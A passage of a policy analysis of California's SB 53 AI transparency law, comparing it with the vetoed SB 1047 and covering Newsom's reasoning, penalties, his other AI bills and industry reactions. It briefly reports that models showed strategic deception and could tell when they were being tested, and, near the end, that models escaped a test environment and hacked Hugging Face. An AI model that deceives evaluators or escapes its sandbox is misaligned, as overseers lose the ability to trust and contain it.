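| Third-party evaluation | Protect outside researchers legally and have independent parties check companies' claims | Makes large developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments |

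The group's case for transparency relied partly on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. On average, they scored 47 per cent for disclosing risks, 31 per cent for disclosing what they were doing to reduce them, and 15 per cent, their lowest score, for disclosing the effects of their models after release. SB 53 does not cover those effects or training data, though Newsom had signed a separate law on training data, AB 2013, in 2024.

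SB 53's incident reporting rules closely match what Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The group warned that overly broad criteria could bury useful reports among irrelevant ones, so they advised starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it later. This supports SB 53's short list of incidents and its focus on harm that has already occurred. The group also suggested letting agencies expand the criteria as they learn. SB 53 did not give Cal OES that power, so the Legislature will have to amend the list if it proves too short.

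The group observed that existing whistleblower laws often protect only people who report lawbreaking. An employee who reports that a company released a model in breach of its own safety policy might therefore be unprotected. SB 53 partly closes this gap, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now violates the Act. The group did not insist on covering contractors, which it said could strengthen accountability but would also raise costs. SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers if they worked on critical risks.

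### The revenue threshold

SB 53 departs from the report most plainly in its treatment of company size. The bill originally had no revenue test. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed one of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups, according to its analysis. The September amendments raised it to $500 million. By then, the Working Group had cautioned against such generic thresholds because small companies can build influential and risky models, and a size test may catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

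Business groups used the first of these reasons against SB 53. In a joint letter reproduced by the Assembly committee, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size." They cited DeepSeek, which the Working Group had used as an example of a small developer with a powerful model. They said the bill would burden responsible large companies and fail to cover dangerous models from small ones.

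The letter made a good point about consistency. A model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous whether its developer earned $100 million or $600 million last year. Newsom had made nearly the same argument when he vetoed SB 1047. But the letter overstated the gap by saying that the bill covered models above the computing threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models.

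DeepSeek is also a poor example to use against the revenue test. As Carnegie researchers pointed out, its latest models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Act would not have covered them even without the revenue test. The example is a much better argument against the computing threshold. To cover DeepSeek, lawmakers would have had to lower that threshold or judge models by what they can do, and either change would probably have brought in more companies.

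The Working Group's other worry, about large companies in unrelated industries, hardly applies to SB 53. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a frontier model.

A more general reply is that a badly aimed disclosure rule burdens companies less than a badly aimed liability rule. Suppose a rich company trains a model that is above the threshold but turns out to be harmless. Under SB 53, it has to publish a framework and a report. Bommasani and colleagues noted that companies already produce much of this kind of information for their own use, and Anthropic told lawmakers that SB 53 would formalise what it and many competitors were already doing. Under SB 1047, the same company would have had to pay for yearly audits, build a shutdown capability, and worry that a court might later find its precautions inadequate.

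That reply applies only to models the law includes by mistake, not to dangerous models it leaves out. If a small developer releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic, the low cost of the rules for larger companies does not reduce the harm. The low cost of disclosure is, if anything, a reason to extend the full duties to every frontier developer, since small companies could afford them more easily than the duties in SB 1047. Lawmakers instead spared smaller companies, and Anthropic defended that choice by arguing that such companies were less likely to build powerful models.

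### The missing audits

SB 1047 would have required independent audits from 2026. In July 2025, the Assembly committee added a milder version to SB 53, under which outside auditors would check each year whether a company was following its own safety protocol. The committee delayed this requirement until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the requirement in September.

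This moved the bill away from the Working Group's advice. The group had studied how oil companies handled their own research on climate change. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy, while the company publicly presented such projections as uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that when a company knows far more than the public about its product's dangers, someone independent should check what it says. They did not accuse AI companies of motives similar to those of the oil companies.

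The argument for independent checking is that outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and they don't depend on the company for money. But many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a researcher who looks for flaws risks losing access or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a legal "safe harbor" for this work. SB 53 contains no such protection. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, so those provisions don't protect an outside tester who finds something alarming.

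Anthropic was too generous when it told the committee that SB 53 implements "trust but verify" through disclosure. The Working Group treated disclosure as necessary but often insufficient without separate verification. Under SB 53, verification depends mainly on an employee speaking up, the Attorney General investigating, or an outsider noticing that a company's published claims don't match its behaviour. A company must say how far it used outside evaluators, but it can lawfully report that it used none.

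### Penalties for a $100 million training run

For a first violation, SB 1047 capped its main civil penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For later violations, the cap was 30 per cent. Except for fine-tuned models, the bill covered only those that cost more than $100 million to train, so the lowest caps for a model trained from scratch would have been roughly $10 million and $30 million. For a $1 billion training run, they would have been $100 million and $300 million.

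SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost. For the $100 million training run, SB 1047's maximum was ten times as high for a first violation and 30 times as high for a repeat.

But these penalties are for different things. SB 1047's penalty applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The Assembly committee summarises this as a penalty for harm caused by the model, but the developer also had to have broken the law. SB 53's penalty applies to a failure to publish, report or follow a framework, even if nobody is in danger.

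| Violation by a large developer with a $100 million model | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First violation, and people are hurt | Up to $10 million, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million |
| Later violation, and people are hurt | Up to $30 million, plus possible damages | Up to $1 million |
| Failure to publish the safety plan, with no harm or imminent threat | None of the penalty tied to training costs, though the Attorney General could seek a court order | Up to $1 million |

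SB 53 therefore imposes higher fines for missing paperwork than SB 1047 would have. The business groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty.

The comparison also leaves out much of what made SB 1047 costly. The Attorney General could have sought damages, including punitive damages, on top of the civil penalty, and in a disaster those damages might have been much larger than $30 million. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. SB 53's fines can add up, since a company that commits ten separate violations could owe $10 million, but SB 1047 would have exposed developers to much greater losses in the cases it was written to prevent.

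### What changed in a year?

The simplest explanation is that Newsom received a different bill. SB 53 has no ban on release, no audits, no Board and no duty to be able to shut a model down. An earlier draft required developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the September text does not list this among the required subjects. These changes fit Newsom's 2024 complaint about stringent standards and his worry about curtailing innovation. They also won some industry support. Anthropic contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued the previous attempt.

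Newsom's office was also more involved in the details of SB 53. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill. In 2025, according to Encode, the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, so the text was less likely to contain something Newsom could not accept.

Still, SB 53 did not fix most of the problems Newsom had identified in SB 1047. Taken at face value, his 2024 objections about model size, small models and deployment were good reasons to veto SB 53 as well. The bill's contents explain his decision only if he cared more about the burden on companies than those objections suggest.

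The evidence had also changed. Bommasani and colleagues devoted part of their report to developments since the veto:

- OpenAI rated its models' risk as medium for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomy in February 2025. In April it wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.
- Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It had designed these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons.
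- Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for helping with serious cyberattacks.
- Several companies' models showed more signs of strategic deception, and some could often tell when researchers were testing them.

This evidence supports disclosure in particular, because much of it came from reports that companies had published voluntarily. SB 53 makes large developers keep publishing reports like these. But growing danger is a poor explanation for Newsom's change of mind, because it is a reason to regulate more strictly and he signed the weaker bill. The report also described two trends in computing power. Developers were getting better results by using more of it when a model runs, not just when they train it, and they needed less of it to build a model of a given ability. Both trends make training compute a worse guide to risk, so his objection to SB 1047's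 threshold was stronger in 2025 than when he made it.

Federal policy had shifted too. In his veto message, Newsom cited several expert efforts already under way, including guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. By June 2025, as the Working Group noted, President Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked, which weakened the case for waiting for federal action. But Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law in 2024 either, and Wiener complained of its "continuing paralysis" on the day of the veto. Newsom could have used the lack of federal rules to justify signing SB 1047, so it explains why he wanted some California law in 2025 but not why he preferred SB 53.

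Politics is the hardest explanation to test. In 2024 Newsom faced heavy lobbying from both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Meta opposed SB 1047, and that OpenAI and Democrats in Congress such as Nancy Pelosi feared it could stifle innovation. Elon Musk and many Hollywood figures wanted him to sign it. Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of that year, though this also covered dozens of other bills. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall.

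Those ties make it plausible that he listened closely to the industry, but they do not show that donations or lobbying decided the veto. He had signed laws that technology groups opposed, including limits on addictive social media feeds for children. The ties were also publicly known in 2025, when he signed SB 53 over the objections of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association.

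Newsom's remarks suggest that SB 1047 was a close call. The Los Angeles Times reported that, days before the veto, he said it was the kind of bill where the decision depended on "who the last person on the call was." If he was that undecided, a much lighter bill backed by a major AI company could have been enough to change the outcome. A second veto would also have been harder to defend, because he had promised to work on legislation and chosen the experts himself, and lawmakers had then sent him a bill that cited those experts' report.

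The best-supported explanation is that SB 53 placed a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047. That difference appears throughout the bill's text and matches at least part of what Newsom said in 2024. This explanation cannot be fully separated from politics, because lawmakers made many of the cuts to satisfy opponents. The new evidence and the lack of federal regulation gave Newsom stronger reasons to sign a bill, but they would have been equally good reasons to sign one that required audits.

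## How did he present California as balancing innovation and safety?

Newsom presented SB 53 as a compromise that protected people without holding back an industry California dominates. He made this case in an interview five days before signing the bill and again in the press release announcing the signing. The economic figures in the release show the industry's size, but not how regulation affects it. His other AI decisions that autumn show more clearly what he meant by balance. He was willing to regulate how companies behave, but he would not sign a bill that might take a widely used product away from people.

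### The interview with Bill Clinton

On 24 September 2025, Newsom told former president Bill Clinton at the Clinton Global Initiative conference in New York that he had a bill on his desk that "strikes the right balance," and added, "We worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry." He did not name the bill, and his office declined to say which one he meant, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Gov. Newsom Endorses More Oversight of AI Sector* (2025).

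In *California Gov. Gavin Newsom says he will sign AI regulation*, a Sacramento Bee report, Russell took Newsom's remarks to be about SB 53. This was reasonable because the bill had reached Newsom the day before, and he used almost the same words when he signed it. But lawmakers had also passed bills that month on chatbots and on AI in the workplace, and Newsom's quoted remarks did not include a promise to sign.

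Newsom told Clinton that California had a responsibility to lead because so many leading AI companies were there. "We support risk-taking, but not recklessness," he said. He contrasted this with a "let it rip" attitude, which he attributed to David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Russell reported that Newsom wanted California to "continue to dominate" while dealing with people's legitimate concerns.

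His line about industry is a fair description of SB 53. Lawmakers had weakened the bill partly to satisfy opponents, but the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, as Gutierrez noted in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. We can't infer from their opposition how much the bill would cost companies, because trade groups often oppose cheap rules too.

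### The press release

Newsom's office announced the signing under a headline about "advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry." In the release, Newsom said California "has proven" that it can regulate to protect communities while ensuring the AI industry "continues to thrive," and that the legislation "strikes that balance."

In the release, Newsom presented the industry's dominance as evidence that regulation does no harm. This is a stronger claim than the one he made in New York, where he cited that dominance as a reason for California to take responsibility.

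Newsom's release sorts the Act's provisions under five headings: transparency, innovation, safety, accountability and responsiveness. The only item under "Innovation" is CalCompute, which the Act did not fund, so SB 53 gave researchers and start-ups nothing they could use when Newsom signed it. The Act's main concession to innovation was to require less than SB 1047, which the release does not mention.

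Newsom's office also argued in the release that safety rules can help the industry by building public trust. People who trust AI may use it more, so California might not have to give up much innovation to get more safety. This is plausible, but the office gave no evidence that disclosure rules have this effect. Trust would also be misplaced if the rules didn't make the models safer.

The release included a joint statement from the three leaders of the Working Group. They were more restrained than Newsom, writing that the Act "moves us towards" the transparency and "trust but verify" principles in their report.

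### Where the economic figures came from

The release backs up its claim of "AI dominance" with these figures:

- California is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies.
- In 2024, 15.7 per cent of all US job postings in AI were in California.
- In 2024, more than half of global venture capital funding for AI and machine-learning start-ups went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- Three of the four companies that have been worth more than $3 trillion are Californian: Google, Apple and Nvidia.

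The jobs figure is the only one with a named source, Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. Texas came second with 8.8 per cent and New York third with 5.8 per cent. The figure counts job advertisements, not hires, and California would lead many such rankings because it has the most people.

The release gives no source for the venture capital figure. Even if it is right, a few very large deals can determine a region's share in a given year. Upstox's *Top 10 AI startups from Forbes AI 50 List* (2025) puts OpenAI's total funding at $63.92 billion, more than three times that of Databricks, the next company on its list. The venture capital figure therefore partly reflects investors' demand for OpenAI and a handful of similar companies.

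Newsom has used the count of 32 companies to support opposite decisions, first in his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047 and then in signing SB 53. The California Governor's Office had earlier put the number at 35, in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* (2023) that September and in *California is now home to the most Fortune 500 companies* (2024) the following June. It used the figure of 32 in March 2025, in *California is home to 32 of the top 50 AI companies* (2025).

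Eleven days before the signing, the governor's office published *Californication of AI* (2025), a reply to Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. It listed California as home to 33 of the top 50 "privately held" AI companies. The signing release went back to 32 and omitted "privately held." By December, the California Governor's Office (2025) was using 33 again, still without that qualifier.

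The most likely origin is the AI 50, an annual list from Forbes magazine. It has the right number of companies, and Upstox describes them as the most promising privately held ones. Axios' *California goes all in on AI* (2023) reported that California accounted for over 80 per cent of the US companies on the 2023 list, which fits a count of 35 if at most 43 of the 50 were American. Forbes had published its 2025 list by April of that year, so the 32 in the signing release was probably left over from the 2024 list.

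If so, the error of one company is minor. The missing words matter more because a list of private companies excludes Google, Apple and Nvidia, which the release presents as Californian AI companies a few lines later. "Top" also means promising in a magazine's judgement, so the list is not a ranking by size or technical ability.

### What the figures can and cannot show

Together, these figures are good evidence that California has a very large AI industry and that investors favour it, and no plausible correction to them would change that. Because the industry is so large, a well-designed state law could reach many of the companies that matter, but a badly designed one could do unusual damage there. This is why the same count of companies could appear in both a veto message and a signing announcement.

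The figures cannot show that SB 53 leaves the industry unharmed, because they all describe the period before it took effect. They could support the weaker argument that regulation does not always drive companies away, since AI companies grew in California when it already had privacy laws and other technology rules. But those companies may have stayed in spite of the rules, because of the state's universities, investors and supply of engineers. The figures also cannot show whether the industry would have grown faster without those rules.

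Suppose a law reduced the Bay Area's share of global AI funding from 56 per cent to 53 per cent. That would be a substantial loss, but the Governor's office could still truthfully report that the area received more than half of the funding.

Counts of companies are an especially poor test of this law. Most of the Forbes 50 probably have no duties under SB 53, because few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations. The list includes businesses such as Databricks, which Upstox describes as a data storage and analytics company. A frontier developer also could not avoid the law just by moving its headquarters to Texas, so the number of headquarters in California might stay the same even if the law were expensive to follow. Better evidence would be how much covered developers spend on compliance and whether they delay or withhold models because of the law.

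### The other AI bills on his desk

SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI bills that lawmakers sent Newsom in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Weighs Novel AI Bills vs. Tech Economy* (2025) said he faced a dilemma between Silicon Valley's lead in AI and lawmakers' attempts to limit the technology's harms. On 13 October, his last day to act, he made decisions on five bills about chatbots, work and liability.

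| Bill | What it does, or would have done | Decision | Newsom's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, companion chatbots | Makes operators tell users that the chatbot is not human, maintain a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and keep sexually explicit material from minors | Signed | Without "real guardrails," technology can endanger children |
| AB 1064, children's use of chatbots | Would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour | Vetoed | It might unintentionally ban minors from using these products at all |
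| SB 7, automated workplace decisions | Would have made employers notify workers about such systems and stopped them from firing or disciplining people by software alone | Vetoed | The notices were unfocused, the restrictions were too broad, and privacy regulations would cover part of the problem |
| AB 316, AI liability | Stops people who develop, modify or use AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Signed | Clear accountability for harm |
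| SB 771, liability for social media algorithms | Would have made platforms liable for algorithms that relay content violating certain civil rights laws | Vetoed | Premature until the state knows whether existing civil rights laws are enough |

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) and the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) print Newsom's veto messages in full, including his reasons. His office listed no signing message for SB 243 or AB 316, so his reasons for signing those bills come from its press release, *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025). The release, issued two weeks after he signed SB 53, also lists that law among those that protect children and make technology safer.

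### Two bills on chatbots

The contrast between the two companion chatbot bills is the clearest sign of what Newsom would accept. Companion chatbots can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. SB 243 mostly regulates operators' conduct, whereas AB 1064 would have judged operators by what their chatbots could do.

Suppose a company builds a companion app whose filters block conversations encouraging self-harm, but its engineers know they occasionally fail. Under SB 243, the company can keep offering the app to teenagers if it maintains its safety protocol, reminds them every three hours to take a break, and meets its other duties. AB 1064 would have required it to exclude teenagers because a failure was foreseeable. No developer can guarantee that a chatbot built on a general-purpose model will never say something harmful, so Newsom's fear of accidentally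 banning teenagers from such apps was realistic.

He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely, and that the state cannot prepare them for it by keeping it from them. This argument is weaker, because teenagers can learn how AI works and where it goes wrong without having an artificial companion, and a temporary ban might have given companies a strong reason to build safer ones. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, described the bill in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) as requiring companies to meet basic safety standards before offering these products to minors.

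Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign by the industry. On 19 September, a coalition led by CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, had asked Newsom to veto the bill, complaining that its definitions were vague and its standards for what a company should know were unreasonable. TechNet, another trade group, ran social media ads saying the bill would harm innovation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025). Tech Policy Press judged in *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that he had largely sided with these groups.

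The coalition got the outcome it wanted, but its lobbying does not prove that Newsom's stated reason was false. He did not repeat its complaints about definitions and knowledge standards, and his own objection follows from the bill's text. SB 243 was also a substantive law. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, stresses that it lets families sue developers who break the rules. SB 53 gives no such right to people injured by a frontier model.

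Newsom promised to work with lawmakers on another bill for young users in 2026, building on SB 243, but did not specify what restrictions he would accept. Axios asked his office what changes would satisfy him and got no reply (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

On the day he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, Newsom promised further work on the subject and signed SB 896, a milder law that requires Cal OES to expand its work on AI threats to critical infrastructure, according to the California Governor's Office (2024). In 2025 he again rejected a strict bill, signed a milder one, and promised to return to the problem.

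### Employers and lawsuits

Besides requiring a human to review dismissals, SB 7 would have let workers request the data behind a decision and barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input to an automated system. Newsom objected that ratings can help employers reward good staff. He agreed that employers sometimes misuse these systems, but he wanted lawmakers to address specific abuses and to see first how well the California Privacy Protection Agency's forthcoming rules worked.

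This objection is reasonable when applied to the limit on ratings, but less convincing against the central proposal, which would require a person to be involved before someone loses a job. That requirement addresses a specific misuse, and Newsom himself said the privacy rules would only partially cover such cases.

AB 316 affects far more businesses than SB 53 because it applies to anyone who develops, modifies or uses an AI system that harms someone. If a company's AI agent sends a customer's savings to the wrong account, the company cannot defend itself by saying the agent acted on its own. But the law removes only one defense and imposes no paperwork, so it costs a business nothing until someone sues. That may be why Newsom accepted it so readily, though he did not say so.

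### Was there a consistent rule?

One possible rule is that Newsom accepted disclosure requirements and refused broad restrictions. His signing of SB 53 and his veto of AB 1064 both fit this rule. So does AB 853, signed on 13 October, which expands the state's requirements for disclosing AI-generated content, though he asked lawmakers to fix its technical problems before it took effect.

This rule has too many exceptions among his other decisions. Latham & Watkins lists several laws he signed that go well beyond disclosure. AB 489 bans AI systems from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. AB 621 lets victims of deepfake pornography sue people who knowingly help distribute it. AB 325 restricts the use of shared pricing algorithms to coerce competitors or restrain trade.

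He also vetoed several disclosure requirements. Besides SB 7's notices to workers, he rejected SB 11, which would have required tools that create digital replicas of people to link to a warning about legal liability. He doubted that a warning would deter anyone who wanted to impersonate others. He vetoed AB 682, which would have made health insurers publish data on claims and prior authorisation, because it duplicated a law he had just signed.

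His decisions better fit a narrower rule that he would not sign a bill that might keep people from using a general-purpose AI product. SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, and AB 1064 might have barred minors from chatbots. None of the AI laws he signed in 2025 does anything comparable. AB 621 could shut down a service, but only one that supports deepfake pornography. SB 243 limits what chatbots may show children but does not bar children from using them.

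This explains why he rejected the strictest bills, but he vetoed some mild ones too. He preferred to wait on several bills, including SB 7, SB 771 and AB 682, because existing law or pending regulations might already deal with the problem. That is consistent with his demand for evidence in 2024, though he did not apply that standard to every bill.

Newsom's veto of AB 93 on 11 October is the decision that fits least well with SB 53. The bill would have required data centres to give their water supplier an estimate of their water use when first applying for a business licence, and a report on their annual use when renewing it. Newsom wrote that he was "reluctant to impose rigid reporting requirements about operational details" without understanding the full impact on businesses and consumers. Twelve days earlier, he had signed a law requiring AI developers to report much more complicated details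 of their operations. He could have defended the difference by saying that the Working Group's experts had studied frontier AI for him first, but they had not told him what SB 53 would cost.

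## How did AI companies and business groups read the decision?

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI and Meta praised parts of it only after Newsom had signed it. The trade associations that represent many technology companies opposed it. They complained about penalties, deadlines and secrecy, but the Act addresses some of those complaints better than they acknowledged.

### Anthropic and the level playing field

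Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, five days before the final vote. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The company argued mainly that, without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with rivals. It said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional."

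Suppose two large companies release equally capable models. One publishes test results showing that its model gives some help to people trying to make a weapon, and gets a week of bad headlines, while the other avoids them by publishing nothing about its tests. The first company now has a reason to disclose less next time. If both models are above the computing threshold, SB 53 bars the second company from publishing nothing.

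In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature said the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

The Act does less to even out competition than Anthropic suggested, because each company still decides what its framework promises and how much detail its summaries contain. A company breaks the law if it promises to run a particular test before every release and then skips it, but a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to test "as appropriate". The Act therefore stops companies from gaining an advantage by disclosing nothing, but they can still gain one by disclosing little, and they have some reason to keep their promises vague.

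In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic said developers should have to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. It also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules.

The company also had a commercial interest in the bill. It already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the Act would require little new work from it and might require more from a less open rival. This interest doesn't make its argument wrong. A company that discloses a lot would want its competitors to do the same whether it cared about safety, profit or both.

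On the day of the signing, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, said the company had helped develop safeguards that create "real accountability." The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Clark also called federal standards essential to avoid a patchwork of state rules, The Hill reported.

### OpenAI, Meta and the companies that said nothing

OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government." Meta called the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. KQED took Meta's statement as a sign that other developers now supported Wiener's effort. Lima-Strong more accurately observed that neither company had openly championed the bill.

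OpenAI had in fact tried to steer California in another direction. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, the August letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to accept European or federal commitments as compliance with state rules, never mentions SB 53. But it argues against much of what the bill would do:

- Federal agencies can carry out tests that a state "simply cannot do," because they have access to sensitive information and national security expertise.
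- Companies in China are unlikely to obey US state laws and would gain from rules that burden their American competitors.
- California might create a version for AI of its Environmental Quality Act, the environmental review law that developers often blame for delaying construction.

The first argument is a good one against having state officials test models for dangerous abilities, but SB 53 leaves that testing to the companies and requires them to report the results. The second is partly right, since California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no presence in the United States. But the same problem would affect almost any American regulation, including the federal rules that OpenAI said it wanted.

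GovTech's *Newsom Vows to Sign AI Bill, Other Tech Bills Await Action* quoted Lehane's letter and described OpenAI and Meta as vocal opponents of the legislation. This background helps explain OpenAI's friendlier statement after the signing, which praised the one feature of the Act that resembled the company's own request. The statement made that feature sound broader than it is, since the federal route covers only incident reporting.

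Neither Lima-Strong nor KQED quoted any reaction to the signing from Google, Microsoft or Elon Musk's xAI, and the lack of quotes doesn't show what those companies thought of it. Companies can also leave criticism to a trade association such as the Chamber of Progress, which called on Newsom to veto SB 53. The Verge described the group in 2024 as representing Amazon, Meta and Google. If Meta was still a member a year later, it praised a law that its association had asked Newsom to veto.

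### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Most of these organisations were milder about SB 53 than about SB 1047.

| | SB 1047 in 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cautious support | Endorsed it before passage and praised the signing |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for a different approach, then welcomed "harmonization" |
| Meta | Opposed, and welcomed the veto | Called it "a positive step" after the signing |
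| Google | Welcomed the veto | Not quoted in Lima-Strong's or KQED's report |
| xAI | Musk supported the bill | Not quoted in either report |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Asked for a veto | Opposed unless amended |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Asked for a veto | Opposed, then promised to work with the governor |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |

The entry for xAI is based on a post by Musk that Fortune (2024) reported, not on a company statement. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) is the source for the 2024 positions of the Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, and lists both among the signers of a letter to Newsom.

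OpenAI's change of position is the most interesting because the company's earlier principle cannot justify it. In its letter opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. It said states would weaken the federal effort by competing for the few available experts. It thought states should deal with problems such as biased hiring and deepfakes, and help build data centres and power plants.

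SB 53 covers the same national security risks as SB 1047, so by OpenAI's reasoning against the earlier bill, the company should have objected just as strongly to this one. But by August 2025, it was asking California to treat compliance with other frameworks as meeting the state's requirements, thereby accepting that the state might have some. The most likely reason is that SB 53 would require much less of the company. The revocation of the Biden executive order, which OpenAI had cited as evidence of federal progress, may also have contributed.

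The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) had told Newsom that SB 1047 "missed the mark entirely" and contained "industry-killing" requirements for checking customers. In 2025 the chamber and its allies thanked lawmakers for "meaningful improvements" to SB 53 and asked for further changes.

### Would the Act entrench the biggest companies?

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged that SB 53 had some thoughtful provisions for start-ups. But he said the law was wrong to regulate "how the technology is developed," and that doing so risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players."

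People who argue that regulation entrenches large companies usually point to the fixed costs of compliance. A company needs lawyers, safety staff and review procedures however few customers it has, so the same rule is a bigger burden for a small company. If the burden is large enough, small companies leave the market or never enter it, and the large firms the rule was supposed to restrain face less competition.

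SB 53 largely avoids burdening start-ups. Most build products on other companies' models and have no duties under the Act. A start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model also has no duties, unless it uses more than 10^26 operations of its own. A start-up that trains a frontier model has only the lighter duties, and is not subject to the Act's civil penalty, until its revenue passes $500 million.

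The argument works better for companies just above the revenue threshold. Suppose the full duties cost any large developer $3 million a year, a made-up figure. A company with $510 million in revenue would spend about 0.6 per cent of it on compliance, roughly 40 times the 0.015 per cent that a company with $20 billion would spend. Still, a company that can afford to train a frontier model and earns half a billion dollars a year is unlikely to go out of business over that cost.

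McCune's objection to regulating development is partly accurate, because some of the Act's duties begin before a model's release. But the Act doesn't require or forbid any method of training a model.

Investors may have been thinking about future legislation. The Legislature wrote in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time." If lawmakers extend the full duties to small developers, McCune's warning will be much more relevant.

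Events in 2026 gave the argument new life from an unexpected direction. On 21 August 2026, a month after its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the company wanted the law to require two things:

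- monitoring of new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, while companies are still training and evaluating them;
- stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had required substantial engineering work and computing power, and had delayed its research.

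Monitoring a model throughout training takes more work than describing its risks in a report, so the fear that regulation will entrench large companies is more reasonable for OpenAI's proposal than for the Act Newsom signed. Whether the proposal would hurt start-ups depends mainly on whether lawmakers keep the revenue threshold. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI had argued for sparing small developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily.

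### The requests from business groups

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. In a joint letter included in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, they objected to the revenue threshold and asked for changes to the 5 September text. That text was the final version, so the Act meets their requests only where the text already did.

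A **right to cure** would have given a company at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could penalise it. If a large developer published a report on a new model but forgot to list the languages the model supports, it could add them within that period and owe no penalty. Under SB 53, the developer violates the law when it releases the model, and correcting the report later does not cancel the violation.

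The Act contains no right to cure, so this request failed. Companies do have some protection from harsh treatment, because the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and only the Attorney General can sue. Omitting a few languages would presumably bring a small penalty or none. A general right to cure would have let a company publish no framework at all, wait for a warning from the state, and then comply within 60 days without penalty. It also could not have fixed a late incident report, since the state would already have lost the early warning. The groups had a fair case for a right limited to minor paperwork errors, which would have avoided both problems.

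The groups objected that a company might not know all the facts about an incident within 15 days. The Act keeps the deadline, but the first report needs only basic facts, and the company can amend it when it learns more.

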